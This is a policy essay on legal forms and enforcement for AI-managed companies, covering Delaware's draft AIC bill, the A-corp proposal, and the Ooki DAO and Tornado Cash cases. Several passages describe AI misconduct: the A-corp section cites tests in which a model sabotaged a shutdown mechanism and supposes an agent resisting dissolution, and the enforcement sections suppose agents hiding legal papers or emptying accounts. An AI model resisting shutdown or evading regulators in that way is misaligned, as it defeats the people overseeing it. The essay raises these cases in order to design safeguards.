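Some states had already allowed software to help manage companies. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group whose members usually vote with digital tokens, while programs on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, count the votes and carry out the results. Wyoming and Tennessee let a DAO register as a legal entity, and their statutes recognise governance "exercised through a consensus algorithm", as Arbel and colleagues note.

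These forms are a limited precedent for an AI manager, because the program in a typical DAO follows fixed rules and the members decide what to do, whereas an AI manager makes decisions itself. Wyoming's law dissolves a DAO that has approved no proposals and taken no action for a year. This removes abandoned organisations, but an AI manager could keep a company active long after its owners had lost interest.

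DAOs are also a poor model for an ownership rule. Arbel and colleagues want the state to know who owns each company, and they point out that blockchain systems are designed to operate without a government and to let people stay anonymous.

### Delaware's draft bill

The Delaware General Assembly's draft, dated 2 June 2026, would create a company form called the artificial intelligence company (AIC). For now, AICs could operate only in a regulatory sandbox, like the one Utah runs for legal services. A committee with ten voting members, including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice, would admit applicants. Each test could last up to 24 months, and the law would expire 36 months after it passed unless the legislature extended it.

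An AIC has exactly one owner, called its member. The chapter on company law allows the member to be a human being or a Delaware company, partnership or statutory trust. But under the sandbox chapter, the sandbox accepts applications only from entities formed in Delaware, and the definition of an entity excludes individuals. A person who wanted to own an AIC during the test would therefore have to form another company to own it.

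This may be a drafting slip, since Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe the member as "a person or an entity". But as written, every AIC would start with at least two layers of limited liability between its victims and any human.

The draft presumes that the AI agent managing the company intended its actions and the consequences a careful person would have foreseen. It also presumes that the agent and the AIC know any fact the agent holds or can derive from its training. These presumptions would help a customer who sues for fraud, because fraud claims usually depend on what the defendant knew. They may go too far, since a large language model can derive many facts unrelated to its task.

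#### Capital and the liability shield

The Secretary of State would set a minimum amount of capital. An AIC must hold at least that much in cash or similar assets, and its total assets must exceed its debts plus the minimum. It must also be able to pay its debts on time and have enough capital for its line of business.

Suppose the minimum is $50,000. An AIC with $60,000 in cash, $40,000 of stock and $30,000 of debt passes the numerical tests, because its cash exceeds the minimum and its assets of $100,000 exceed the $80,000 sum of its debt and the minimum. If the agent then spends $25,000 of the cash on advertising, cash falls to $35,000 and the company no longer passes. The owner must add $15,000 to bring cash back to the minimum.

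The owner has limited liability, as in an ordinary LLC. Courts sometimes disregard that protection by treating a company as its owner's instrument or agent. The draft rules out those arguments only if the AIC had adequate capital at the time of the act in question, so a single purchase by the AI agent could weaken the owner's protection before the owner heard about it. The owner also loses protection if it uses the AIC for fraud or wilful lawbreaking, or allows business that it knew or should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose.

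The draft's rules conflict when an AIC causes a large loss. Suppose the same AIC causes $400,000 of damage before it buys the advertising. It would then need more than $480,000 in assets to count as adequately capitalised. The owner must make whatever contributions are "necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and a creditor may enforce that duty. Read literally, this duty would require the owner to pay in more than $380,000, while the owner of an ordinary LLC would normally owe nothing.

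The drafters probably did not intend this. The principal drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that the aim was to keep owners from being automatically liable for the company's debts, as in any LLC. If the legislature prefers the literal reading, victims would be much better protected, but only up to the member's wealth. An applicant must also prove that it is adequately capitalised, but the draft does not expressly require it to remain so. A parent company might therefore pass its money up to its own owners after the committee's approval.

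#### Records and disclosure

The agent must document every action in a signed log. The owner must also document its own actions, which would help show whether a decision was really the agent's. The sandbox participant keeps these records for at least two years after leaving the sandbox, and the state can inspect them on request. The Innovation Attorney, in *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, suggests that the log might become the evidence that defeats the owner's liability shield.

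The public would see much less. Records that participants submit to the sandbox's officials would be exempt from Delaware's Freedom of Information Act, so a journalist could not use a public-records request to find out how often a particular AIC had misled its customers. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) identifies this exemption as the big transparency question. Officials could share the records with other regulators, and the committee would have to publish a final report on the programme.

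Before it deals with a counterparty, an AIC must give the owner's name and contact details, say that it has a liability shield and that the state does not endorse it, and explain when the test will end and how to complain. The draft defines a counterparty as an entity, which again excludes individuals, and allows tests only with counterparties. Taken literally, this would bar an AIC from selling to individual consumers. The drafters may not have intended this either, because the AIC must tell counterparties where to take consumer complaints.

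A counterparty that goes ahead after receiving the notice also agrees to bring any dispute to Delaware's Court of Chancery, but a stranger whom the AIC injures has not agreed to this. The Innovation Attorney asks whether courts in other states would respect the liability shield when their own residents sue.

#### Sale and dissolution

The owner can sell only its whole interest, and only to someone who qualifies as a member. The sale takes effect once the state has filed an amended certificate naming the buyer, who takes on all the seller's obligations. Any other transfer, including a pledge, is void, so an owner could not simply offer the AIC as security for a loan.

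An AIC dissolves automatically if it has no member. Membership ends on bankruptcy or, for a human member, on death. This reverses Bayern's device, because the last owner's departure ends the company instead of letting it continue without an owner. The draft is less clear about who then closes the business. A representative of the last member "may" do so, but nobody has to unless the Court of Chancery appoints a receiver.

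The Secretary of State could also suspend a test and order the AIC dissolved immediately if the Secretary had reasonable grounds to believe that its owner was breaking the law or harming Delaware's residents. The owner could appeal only to the committee, which the Secretary chairs. The Secretary, the Attorney General or a creditor could also ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC that lacked capital, acted unlawfully or had no agent for 30 days.

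Dissolution ends the company's authority to trade, but an agent that still had the passwords could keep taking orders and spending money. To address this, the draft requires the application to describe the emergency measures available to stop the agent. A regulator would be safer if it also tested those measures before admitting the company and made banks block the company's account as soon as it issued an order.

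### The draft as an ownership rule

Suppose Priya owns Harbor LLC, a Delaware company, and Harbor applies to own an AIC. Harbor must name a human point of contact and disclose past convictions, judgments and investigations involving itself and its "key personnel". The draft does not define "key personnel" or require Harbor to name its owners. If Priya has a manager run Harbor, her name might not appear in the application.

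The public certificate would name Harbor as the member and could include only information from a fixed list. Harbor would also have to give the name of a human representative to the AIC's registered agent, which receives legal papers for the company. The draft sets unusually strict standards for the agent, which must serve more than 50 companies that are not AICs and have a staffed office in Delaware. A victim could therefore deliver a lawsuit and reach a person. But the representative might be an employee with no stake in the business, so the victim still might not learn about Priya.

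The committee could fill this gap, because it can add requirements and ask for more information, but it would have little time to do so. The administrator has ten business days to review an application, and the committee normally has to decide within 30 calendar days. It can extend that deadline once by up to 30 days, or by up to 60 days by agreement. By comparison, British regulators have 60 working days to examine someone who wants to acquire a tenth of an insurer.

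A later buyer faces even less scrutiny. If Harbor sold the AIC to another company, the buyer's name would go on the public certificate, but the draft includes no step for approving the buyer. The state might argue that the sandbox covers only the owner it admitted. If Priya instead sold Harbor itself to a convicted fraudster, Harbor would still be the member, so the certificate would remain accurate and the transfer rules would not apply.

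The draft also fails to stop a company with no human owner from owning an AIC. One AIC may not own another, which prevents the simplest chain of AI-managed companies, but an ordinary LLC run by an AI agent may own one. Priya could pass the committee's review, then transfer her interest in Harbor to a second LLC that Harbor owns. The two LLCs would then own each other, with no human owner. The AIC would still have a member, so it would not dissolve automatically. If officials discovered the arrangement, they might have grounds to close the AIC as contrary to public policy.

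Delaware could repair most of this without redesigning the form. The application could require the names of the people at the end of the ownership chain and evidence of their identity, much as Knobel's minimum-human proposal would. If the parent has thousands of shareholders, the law could require the names of the people who control it instead. The draft could treat a change in control of the parent as a transfer, and require approval for both kinds of transfer. It could also dissolve any AIC that went 30 days without a verified human owner.

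The sandbox could also affect ownership rules through exemptions. An applicant lists the state laws and licensing requirements it wants to be exempt from, and the committee may grant an exemption if the responsible agency agrees. The list could include an ownership restriction in a licensed trade. Each agency would then have to decide whether to exempt an AI-managed firm from a rule that still bound its human-managed competitors. Criminal and consumer protection laws would continue to apply.

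### The argument over Delaware's plan

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a ban on AI-managed companies would fail and that the activity would move offshore, onto anonymous systems that no court could reach. They say victims could sue a recognised company and the state could close it. Both have an interest in the plan, since Patibanda-Sanchez would run the sandbox and Nay's company, Norm Ai, leads the partnership developing the framework.

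Their argument is strongest for owners who are willing to be traced. An honest business may accept capital rules and disclosure in return for legal certainty, but someone who wants to avoid responsibility can already give an AI agent control of an ordinary LLC, with no minimum capital and no notice to customers. The AIC would make AI-managed firms easier to trace only if many of them used it, and the draft does not require them to.

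Delaware's legislature has not yet considered the plan. It remained a draft on 19 November, according to Quinn, and Spotlight Delaware reported that lawmakers would not take it up until 2027. It would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a tax and fees.

TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October to ask for documents. The committee's news release, which Targeted News Service carried, described an investigation into "potential for harm" and a lack of transparency.

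### Argentina's bill and the fear of AI persons

Argentina's 2026 bill would also create a company form for AI-managed firms, with a human representative and a promoter, the company-law term for someone who sets a company up. A court could call either person, but neither is necessarily the owner. A representative with no money in the firm and no access to its software could do little beyond receiving a lawsuit. A promoter may know exactly who supplied the money and chose the agent, but may have sold their stake long before anything goes wrong.

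A legislature would have to connect these positions to control to use them as an ownership rule. It could require that the representative have the power to stop the agent, and make the promoter responsible until a verified buyer took over. It would also need to know who could dismiss the representative. If the AI or a hidden owner could do so at will, the representative would be close to a nominee.

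President Javier Milei has courted AI companies since 2024 with the argument that light regulation would attract investment to Argentina. That argument has some force for a country competing with richer ones, and a company form could be a cheap way to attract founders. But this kind of competition between governments for founders is what worried LoPucki. If Delaware requires $50,000 in capital and another government requires none, a founder who cares mainly about cost will register the company elsewhere, even if its customers are in Delaware.

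In his 2024 book *Nexus*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari pointed out that American law already treats corporations as persons with a right to free speech, and asked what would stop an incorporated AI from lobbying and making political donations to expand the rights of AIs. Requiring a human owner would not fully solve this problem, because an AI agent might donate without asking the owner. But the requirement would identify someone who could forbid such donations, and a legislature could bar AI managers from political spending regardless of what the owner wanted.

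Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, raised a different concern in an August 2025 essay. He expected systems that merely seem conscious to persuade many users to campaign for AI rights, and he argued that companies should build AI for people, not to be a person. Delaware's draft gives rights to the company and none to the agent, so it does not depend on whether AI is conscious. But customers who deal every day with a named AI that signs contracts and appears in court papers may confuse it with the company. The law could reduce this confusion by requiring contracts to name the company and its human owner as the responsible parties.

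### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues call their human-owned, AI-run company an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. The owners record their names when they form the company, and a change of ownership takes effect only when it is publicly recorded, as with land in many places. Priya could not secretly sell an A-corp, but the rule would work no better than Delaware's unless it also covered sales of a parent company.

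The main difference from Delaware's draft is that an A-corp needs a digital certificate for everything it does. It signs each act with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature against a matching code in a public registry. The AI manager can give other agents narrow permissions. One agent might be allowed to read emails but not spend money, and another to buy goods worth up to $100. A supplier's computer would check the signature and the limit before accepting an order, and would reject a $500 order from the second agent.

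An act with a valid signature would count as the A-corp's own, so the company could not escape a contract by arguing that one of its agents had misunderstood its instructions. Ordinary companies can sometimes escape liability when an employee acts far outside the job, but Arbel and colleagues consider that defence unsuitable for AI agents, which have no legal identity of their own. The signatures would also link each act to the manager that allowed it and to the human owners.

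They would give those owners limited liability, at least at first, though courts could hold them personally liable if they left the company without adequate capital or ordered the wrongdoing. Limited liability would also encourage people to use the new form. They are willing to drop it if experience shows that owners should bear more of the cost.

Unlike Delaware, they would eventually make the form compulsory for AI agents that take significant actions in public. They expect voluntary use to fall short because pedestrians cannot choose which company's vehicle hits them, and because some customers prefer not to know who they are dealing with. Agents would have to register, and businesses would have to check the registration or risk sharing liability. The requirement might start in high-risk areas such as finance and health care.

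This would close the largest gap in Delaware's plan, but it would place a considerable burden on millions of small businesses, which would need software that could tell an agent from a person and check the agent's credentials. An agent that imitated a human customer could avoid the check, since the proposal imposes no new identification duties on people. The registry would also be no more accurate than the identity checks behind it.

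### Whether owning resources makes AIs accountable

Arbel and colleagues make a more ambitious claim for the A-corp. They argue that it would sort a shifting crowd of models and copies into stable units that the law could reward and punish. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. An agent needs money and computing to achieve any goal.
2. The A-corp holds those resources, and a court can take them.
3. The AI manager therefore shares control only with agents whose goals match its own, and limits what the others can do.
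4. A-corps that choose badly waste their resources and fail, so the survivors are those that act consistently.

In one example, an agent instructed to book a flight to Istanbul controls the A-corp, and a copy instructed to book a flight to Copenhagen asks for access. The first agent could let the copy compare taxi prices but not buy the tickets. For legal purposes, people outside the company need to know only which company signed the purchase, not whether the two agents are "the same" AI.

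The first two steps are plausible, because an agent cannot run without computing power and seizing a company's bank account is a familiar remedy. The claim that managers will guard their resources carefully needs evidence. The three scholars have built an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal incentives, but a response to a stated penalty in a short exercise does not show that a group of agents would protect a common budget for months. Existing business trials also provide little evidence, because human-run companies put up the money and could step in.

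A company can also remain stable while the agent managing it changes. If a supplier replaces the model, the A-corp keeps its name, property and debts, but the new model may weigh risks differently. Luna, the agent at Andon Market, lost its own employee handbook from memory while the shop stayed open. The company's continued existence helps victims collect what they are owed, but it does not keep the manager's goals consistent.

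The opposite problem arises when one agent, or a set of copies with the same goal, runs many companies. Suppose 50 A-corps each have $10,000, and one of them does $200,000 of damage. The victim can collect only $10,000, and the group keeps the other $490,000. If the law treated the group as one company, the victim could collect the full $200,000, or 40% of the group's resources. Arbel and colleagues expect registration and capital costs to discourage such splitting. Whether they do depends on how high the costs are, and raising them would also burden honest small firms.

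A public record of human owners would help more directly. If the same person owned all 50 companies, a court could see that and might combine them. The law would then rely much more on human ownership than on the agents' own incentives to find the right unit.

Another weakness of market selection is that it removes only companies that lose money, and a company can make money by harming people who never sue. When a company does fail, it may have already spent the money needed to compensate its victims. Selection can improve the average company over many years, but regulators have to deal with the companies that fail in the meantime.

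An AI agent that sees an A-corp's survival as its own might resist an order to dissolve the company, which is the order a regulator most needs it to obey. Arbel and colleagues suggest that such an agent might accept the closure of one copy of itself because the company would survive. They also cite tests by the research group Palisade in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Someone other than the AI manager should therefore be able to revoke the key and cut off the company's funds.

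### The designs side by side

| | Zero-member LLC | Delaware's AIC | A-corp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | None after the founder withdraws | One member, which must be a Delaware entity when it applies to the sandbox | One or more identified humans |
| Liability | The LLC's own assets | Mainly the AIC's assets, with exceptions and an unclear duty on the owner to add capital | The company's assets, with personal liability for owners in some cases |
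| Capital | No special minimum | A minimum that the Secretary of State sets | Varies, with more risk to owners if it is inadequate |
| Records | Whatever the program keeps | A signed record of every action, mostly closed to the public | A signature on every action, checked against a public registry |
| Shutdown | Depends on the state's LLC law and on somebody noticing | Automatic without a member, or by order of officials or a court | Loss of registration would cut it off from businesses that check credentials |

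A legislature could combine the A-corp's register of human owners with Delaware's capital rules and power to dissolve. None of these ownership rules covers the supplier of the AI manager, but Delaware's operating agreement already has to summarise the agent, so it could also record who can change the agent.

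## Enforcing the rules against AI-run firms

Capital rules, owner records and powers to dissolve a company achieve little unless somebody can use them against a firm that breaks the law. In a typical enforcement case, the regulator detects the breach, serves legal papers on somebody who has to answer, stops the activity, collects money, and tries to prevent the same people from starting again under a new name. The American case against Ooki DAO, a trading platform with no evident owner, went through most of these stages. No AI managed the platform, but it had no directors or office, and the same could be true of an AI-managed firm.

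### The case against Ooki DAO

From 2019 the company bZeroX ran blockchain software that let people bet on the prices of digital currencies with borrowed money. It promoted the software on a website, charged fees and held administrator keys, which let it change the code, suspend trading and direct users' funds. In August 2021 it transferred control to a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), whose token holders voted on how to use the keys. The software ran as before and kept collecting fees. The founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, allegedly believed the change would put the platform beyond the reach of regulators.

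In September 2022, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, announced a $250,000 settlement with bZeroX and its founders. On the same day, it sued the DAO for offering illegal trades, operating without registration and failing to check customers' identities (CFTC, 2022).

The law applies to any "person", which includes associations. Judge William Orrick ruled that the DAO could be a defendant because it was an unincorporated association, roughly a group of people who pursue a common purpose without forming a company. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023), Orrick took the CFTC's properly pleaded allegations as true because nobody appeared for the DAO, and he ruled against it on every count. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*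 points out that a default judgment is a weak precedent. However, four outside groups did argue the DAO's side of the legal questions.

### Detecting the breach

The CFTC had little trouble finding the platform, which advertised to the public. A breach of an ownership rule is easier to hide. If the owner of an AI-managed firm sells a stranger the password that controls the agent, the share register and the website stay the same.

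An AI-managed firm can keep better records than most human managers do. The Innovation Attorney describes a system from Norm Ai, the company helping to develop Delaware's plan, in which a second AI checks whether the agent is authorized to take each action and records the result. But the checker can fail without anyone noticing, and a dishonest owner could edit the log. A regulator could make edits easier to detect by requiring the firm to file a short code computed from each day's log, since a log changed later would no longer match its code.

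For ownership breaches, the regulator would also need to compare the recorded owners with the people who log in to the system and receive its profits.

### Finding someone to serve

The CFTC could find no physical address for Ooki DAO and no publicly identifiable person to accept the lawsuit papers, according to the law firm Proskauer. The court let the agency serve the DAO by posting the papers in its website's help chat box and on its discussion forum. The CFTC also served Bean and Kistner in person, according to Katten's *No Exemption for DAO from Commodity Exchange Act and CFTC Regulations*. Judge Orrick concluded that the DAO knew about the case and had made a "strategic decision" to stay away. Members had a reason not to appear, because anyone who came forward to defend the DAO risked personal liability.

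If someone serves a lawsuit through an AI-managed firm's chat box, the agent might be the one that receives it. The agent could fail to tell the owner, or it could read the papers and move the firm's money within seconds. The Ooki case took more than eight months from lawsuit to judgment, which is far too long to leave such a firm free to move its money. English courts can freeze a defendant's assets before the defendant learns of the claim, and a regulator of AI-managed firms would need such freezes more often. The law could also treat a message to the agent's published address as notice to the company, so that an owner could not escape a judgment by blaming the agent for losing it.

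### Stopping the activity

Orrick ordered the DAO to take down its website, but the DAO had ignored the lawsuit and could ignore the order too. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Judgment* (2023) therefore also binds any American web host or domain registrar that receives notice of it. These companies must remove the trading pages, preserve documents and tell the CFTC about any other Ooki websites. Orrick reasoned that closing the website might be the only way to make the ban effective, though the judgment did not delete the software from the blockchain.

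An order against an AI-managed firm would need to cover more than its website, because the agent might also take customers' orders by email or through other agents. It should require the owner to give up the passwords and signing keys, and the model's supplier to suspend the agent's access.

Stopping everything at once could hurt customers. If the invented claims firm closed overnight, thousands of people would be waiting for money. A court could appoint a receiver to take over the business and close or run it under the court's supervision. Receivers usually ask the staff what is outstanding, but here the receiver would have to rely on the agent's records. The firm should therefore keep a sealed copy of its credentials with a third party from the start.

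### Collecting money

The $643,542 penalty was three times $214,514, the amount the law allowed for each violation. It did not depend on how much the platform had earned or how much money the DAO held. Neither the judgment nor the CFTC (2023) statement announcing it identified any assets the agency could seize. Kramer Levin's *Ooki DAO Default Judgment* calls collecting the penalty the real test of whether some DAOs are beyond enforcement, because it is hard to connect tokens to real people.

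The founders were easier to pursue. In its 2022 order, the CFTC found them liable both as controllers of bZeroX and as members of the DAO, which made them responsible for debts arising from the DAO's violations. In a separate lawsuit by users of the same platform, a California court accepted that token holders could be jointly liable.

Summer Mersinger, a CFTC commissioner, dissented from the agency's approach. She argued that federal law let the CFTC hold one person liable for another's violation only if that person controlled or aided the violator, or was the principal for whom the violator acted as an agent. The agency had instead borrowed a state-law rule that makes members of a profit-seeking association liable for its debts, according to Winston & Strawn's *CFTC's Charges Against Ooki DAO Could Have Significant Implications for DAOs*.

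Her objection is a good guide for an ownership rule. A member with 0.1% of the votes who argued for identity checks should not face the same liability as the person who holds the keys. For an AI-managed firm, a legislature could make controllers liable for breaches they ordered or could have prevented, and leave passive investors with limited liability.

Customers may have an easier claim than regulators. The Innovation Attorney notes that if an agent exceeds its internal spending limit, ordinary agency law would probably still bind the company to a customer who could not have known about the limit. However, the company might have no money left to honour the contract.

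### Preventing a restart

Orrick treated the platform's earlier move from a company to a DAO as a reason to expect more violations. His judgment permanently bars the DAO from trading and from registering with the CFTC, and the duty to remove web pages also covers pages that the DAO's successors post.

Under British insolvency law, a director of a company that goes into insolvent liquidation generally may not help run another business with the same or a similar name for five years. A director who does so can become personally liable for the new business's debts. This rule would do little to stop an AI-managed firm from restarting, because its name may be its least valuable asset. An owner could copy the agent's instructions and customer list to a new company in minutes, under any name. A better order would bar the old controllers from the trade and forbid anyone with notice of the order from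 using the copied material to resume the same activity.

Any such power depends on a regulator willing to use it. In 2025 the CFTC's acting chair, Caroline Pham, set out to end what she called "regulation by enforcement", especially in digital assets. Paul, Weiss' *CFTC Enforcement 2025 Year in Review* reports her statement that the enforcement division had disposed of half its open matters by May.

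### Tornado Cash and software nobody can change

Ooki's token holders could still change their software. The litigation over Tornado Cash centered on what a government can do when nobody can change the software. Tornado Cash is a mixer, a set of blockchain programs that make digital money harder to trace. Many users deposit equal amounts into a pool, and each later withdraws the same amount to a different address. Some users want privacy for lawful reasons. One, for example, had donated to Ukraine and feared Russian hackers. North Korean hackers used Tornado Cash to launder stolen money.

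Tornado Cash's developers could originally update its pool programs. In 2020 they gave up that power in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, after which nobody could alter or remove the programs. In August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which banned Americans from dealing with it. Six users sued the Treasury over the ban.

The Treasury won in the trial court and lost on appeal in November 2024. Sanctions law lets the government block the "property" of foreign persons. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Willett (2024) held for a three-judge appeal panel that property must be something a person can own. Nobody could exclude others from the unchangeable pools, so nobody owned them. The trial judge had compared the programs to a vending machine, but the appeal court answered that a vending machine has an owner, as Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles*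 (2025) explains. Even under the sanctions, the pools kept running and the North Koreans could still withdraw their money.

The U.S. Department of the Treasury did not appeal. In its *Notice* (2025), it told the court that it had removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025 and that the case was therefore moot. A Texas judge still permanently barred the department from enforcing the old sanctions (Keely, *Feds Barred From Reviving 'Unlawful' Tornado Cash Sanctions*, 2025). A Florida court had upheld the sanctions in 2023, but an appeal court vacated that ruling in July 2025 and ordered the case dismissed (CryptoSlate, *US Court vacates Tornado Cash sanctions ruling, orders Florida case dismissal*).

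Prosecutors had more success against a person, Tornado Cash co-founder Roman Storm. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jury could not agree on two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions, according to Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025). Prosecutors said more than $1 billion in criminal proceeds passed through the business.

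The appeal ruling probably protects few AI-managed firms. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* suggests that the ruling's reasoning would not apply where a DAO keeps some control over its network. Someone can usually change an AI agent's instructions, and the agent holds money and passwords that a person can own. It also needs computing power that somebody sells, whereas the Tornado Cash pools need no separate supplier because the computers that maintain the blockchain also run them.

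### Whom each sanction reaches

Regulators can choose among sanctions that fall on the firm, its owners or the people who run it.

| Sanction | Who bears it | Main weakness against an AI-managed firm |
|---|---|---|
| Fine on the firm | The firm, and its owners up to the value of their stakes | The firm may hold very little |
| Loss of licence | The firm and its owners, who lose future profits | It has no effect in a trade that needs no licence |
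| Suspended votes | The owner | The owner may still control the agent with a password |
| Void share transfer | The buyer and seller | The parties can sell the parent company or hand over the passwords |
| Winding up | The firm, its owners, and often its customers | The agent may keep trading without a legal company |
| Personal liability | Named owners or managers | They may be poor, abroad or invented |
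| Disqualification | Named directors or managers | A nominee can take their place while the same agent continues |

The sanction should match the breach. If an unapproved buyer acquires a well-run AI-operated insurer, winding up the insurer would punish policyholders for the buyer's breach. Suspending the buyer's votes and access to the software, then forcing the buyer to sell its shares, would remove the buyer and leave the insurer in business. Winding up makes more sense for a firm that has no human owner or that exists mainly to break the law.

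Disqualifying a manager is much less effective when an AI makes the firm's decisions. A ban normally works by removing a dishonest manager's judgement from the firm, but an AI-managed firm will behave as before if the next nominal manager leaves the AI's instructions unchanged. A regulator should therefore also order changes to the AI.

### When a fine costs less than the breach earns

A hypothetical firm has $50,000 in capital and can earn an extra $200,000 by breaking the law, with a 20% chance of being caught. If its owner cares only about the average result, a fine has to exceed $1 million to deter the breach, because 20% of $1 million is $200,000. The regulator therefore sets the fine at $1.2 million. In theory, the breach now costs an average of $240,000 in fines, so the owner loses an average of $40,000.

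But the firm cannot pay $1.2 million. If it still has the $200,000 when the regulator catches it, it can pay $250,000 at most. The average cost falls to $50,000, and the breach is worth $150,000 to the owner. If the owner has already taken the $200,000 out as a dividend and the regulator cannot recover it, the firm can pay only $50,000. The average cost is then $10,000, and the breach is worth $190,000. Raising the fine to $10 million would not change the result in either case.

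| Arrangement, with a $1.2 million fine | Most the state can collect | Average cost to the owner | Average result of the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 capital, profit still in the firm | $250,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 gain |
| $50,000 capital, profit paid out | $50,000 | $10,000 | $190,000 gain |
| $500,000 capital, profit still in the firm | $700,000 | $140,000 | $60,000 gain |
| $1 million capital, profit paid out | $1 million | $200,000 | No gain or loss |
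| $50,000 capital, liable owner with $300,000 of other assets | $550,000 | $110,000 | $90,000 gain |
| $50,000 capital, liable owner with $2 million of other assets | $1.2 million | $240,000 | $40,000 loss |

A capital requirement large enough to deter violations on its own would be very expensive for an honest small firm. Owner liability costs honest owners less, but it deters only those with enough to lose. Compulsory insurance would help victims more than it would deter violations, because policies often exclude fines and deliberate wrongdoing.

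Better detection can replace much of the capital. If a firm had $150,000 in capital and still held its $200,000 profit from the breach, the state could collect $350,000. If tamper-evident records raised the chance of detection to 60%, the breach would cost an average of $210,000, more than the profit. This assumes that the owner cannot withdraw the profit first, so a regulator might delay dividends until an auditor had checked the year's records.

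The risk of losing a licence can also deter a firm with little cash. In the table's first row, the breach is worth $150,000 on average. A 20% chance of losing a licence worth $750,000 in future profits would cancel that gain. An established firm may have a licence that valuable, but a company that an agent has just formed probably doesn't.

### Whether penalties can deter an AI

In ACAMS Today, Knobel extends his point about prison to all penalties, because he expects an AI agent not to fear being caught or punished. Critics of Argentina's bill made a similar point about prosecution, according to The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026).

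An AI agent cannot be imprisoned, but it might still respond to fines. If its owner tells it to maximise profit, a capable agent could include likely fines in its plans as a cost. But it could also calculate that breaking a rule would earn more than the expected fine. A human manager might still refuse out of shame or fear for their career, and an agent might refuse because its developer trained it to obey the law, but a regulator cannot assume that every model will.

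A penalty can also work by changing what people around the software do. The sanctions on Tornado Cash are a useful test because the programs could not respond. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that the number of transactions fell by about 72% after the announcement, and the market value of the project's token fell by about 60% from its peak the day before. Many users evidently did not want to risk breaking the law.

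The businesses that processed the transactions reacted more slowly. On the Ethereum blockchain, builders assemble transactions into batches. The share of batches containing Tornado Cash transactions generally rose, but after a court ruled for the Treasury in August 2023, some large builders began to exclude those transactions. Two builders then accounted for more than half of the batches that still included them. These batches tended to pay lower fees, so the researchers concluded that the builders still including the transactions acted on principle rather than for money.

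Deterrence did not stop the mixer from operating. Deposits recovered, and all but the largest pools eventually held more than before the sanctions. The study covers one unusual service whose users cared strongly about privacy, and its results are preliminary. An ordinary AI-managed shop would probably be easier to cut off, because its bank and model supplier have no principled reason to protect it.

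Knobel's argument is strongest for an agent with no owner, where nobody stands to lose the firm's money. But the agent still has to buy computing and receive payments, and penalties can deter the companies that provide these services. A government would then rely on those companies to disable the agent, whether or not penalties would deter the agent itself.

### Acting without the firm's cooperation

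The Ooki judgment used two outside points of control, the web host and the domain registrar. A state can use several others, which differ in how quickly they work and how easily a firm can replace them.

A company register can remove a firm cheaply, but removal has a practical effect only if banks and suppliers check the register and stop dealing with removed firms. The same is true of Delaware's power to dissolve a company.

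Banks are usually the best place to start, because freezing the firm's account stops its spending and preserves money for victims. A bank should also know who opened the account. The freeze doesn't reach accounts at other banks or digital currency that the agent holds itself. Payment networks can stop most sales to consumers. Mastercard keeps a list of merchants that payment processors have dropped for reasons such as fraud, and processors check it before they accept a new merchant. The list includes the merchants' owners, so processors can use it to catch an owner who restarts under a new name, unless the owner uses a nominee.

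Insurers have power over a firm only where cover is compulsory or customers insist on it. An insurer that cancels a policy can close a licensed firm, but it may also leave past customers without compensation. A law that uses insurance for enforcement should therefore require insurers to keep covering a firm's past mistakes after it stops taking new business.

Cloud providers and model suppliers can stop an AI-run firm's work directly. A model supplier may also recognise the same instructions when they reappear under a new company's account, which a bank could not do. But looking for them means reading customers' data, including data from firms that have done nothing wrong. The supplier can do neither if the firm runs an open-weight model, which anybody can download, on its own computers. The state then has to find the computers or the landlord of the premises where they are kept.

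Each of these companies would probably rather refuse a doubtful customer than risk a penalty. If a supplier earns $500 a year from a small AI-managed shop and fears a $100,000 fine for serving one that breaks the rules, it will drop the shop once it sees more than a 0.5% chance that the shop is breaking them. A legislature could reduce this pressure by penalising suppliers only after they ignore a specific order. The firm should also get a hearing within days of an emergency freeze.

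Clear orders also make suppliers more likely to comply. The Treasury gave Ethereum's processors only limited guidance on what counted as a violation, and the New York Fed study found that large builders changed their practices after a court ruled.

It would usually be safer for the regulator to freeze the firm's money, preserve its records and suspend the agent, in that order, before notifying the firm. If the regulator closes the website first, the agent may detect this and empty the account.

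### Firms based abroad

The court in the Ooki case based its jurisdiction on the platform being open to American users, some token holders having voted in the United States, and the founders having acted for the DAO while in the country. An AI-managed firm might have American customers but no owner, employee or office in the United States. A court could probably still hear a case about sales to those customers, but it would have nobody to arrest and perhaps no assets to seize.

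Moving abroad is cheaper for an AI-managed firm, which may have no staff or premises to relocate. Argentina's bill would give such firms a possible destination by making human shareholders optional. A promoter would still have to accept unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation, and the company would need a human compliance officer wherever anti-money-laundering rules apply. If the promoter's liability covers only those early obligations, it may not help a customer whom the company cheats three years later.

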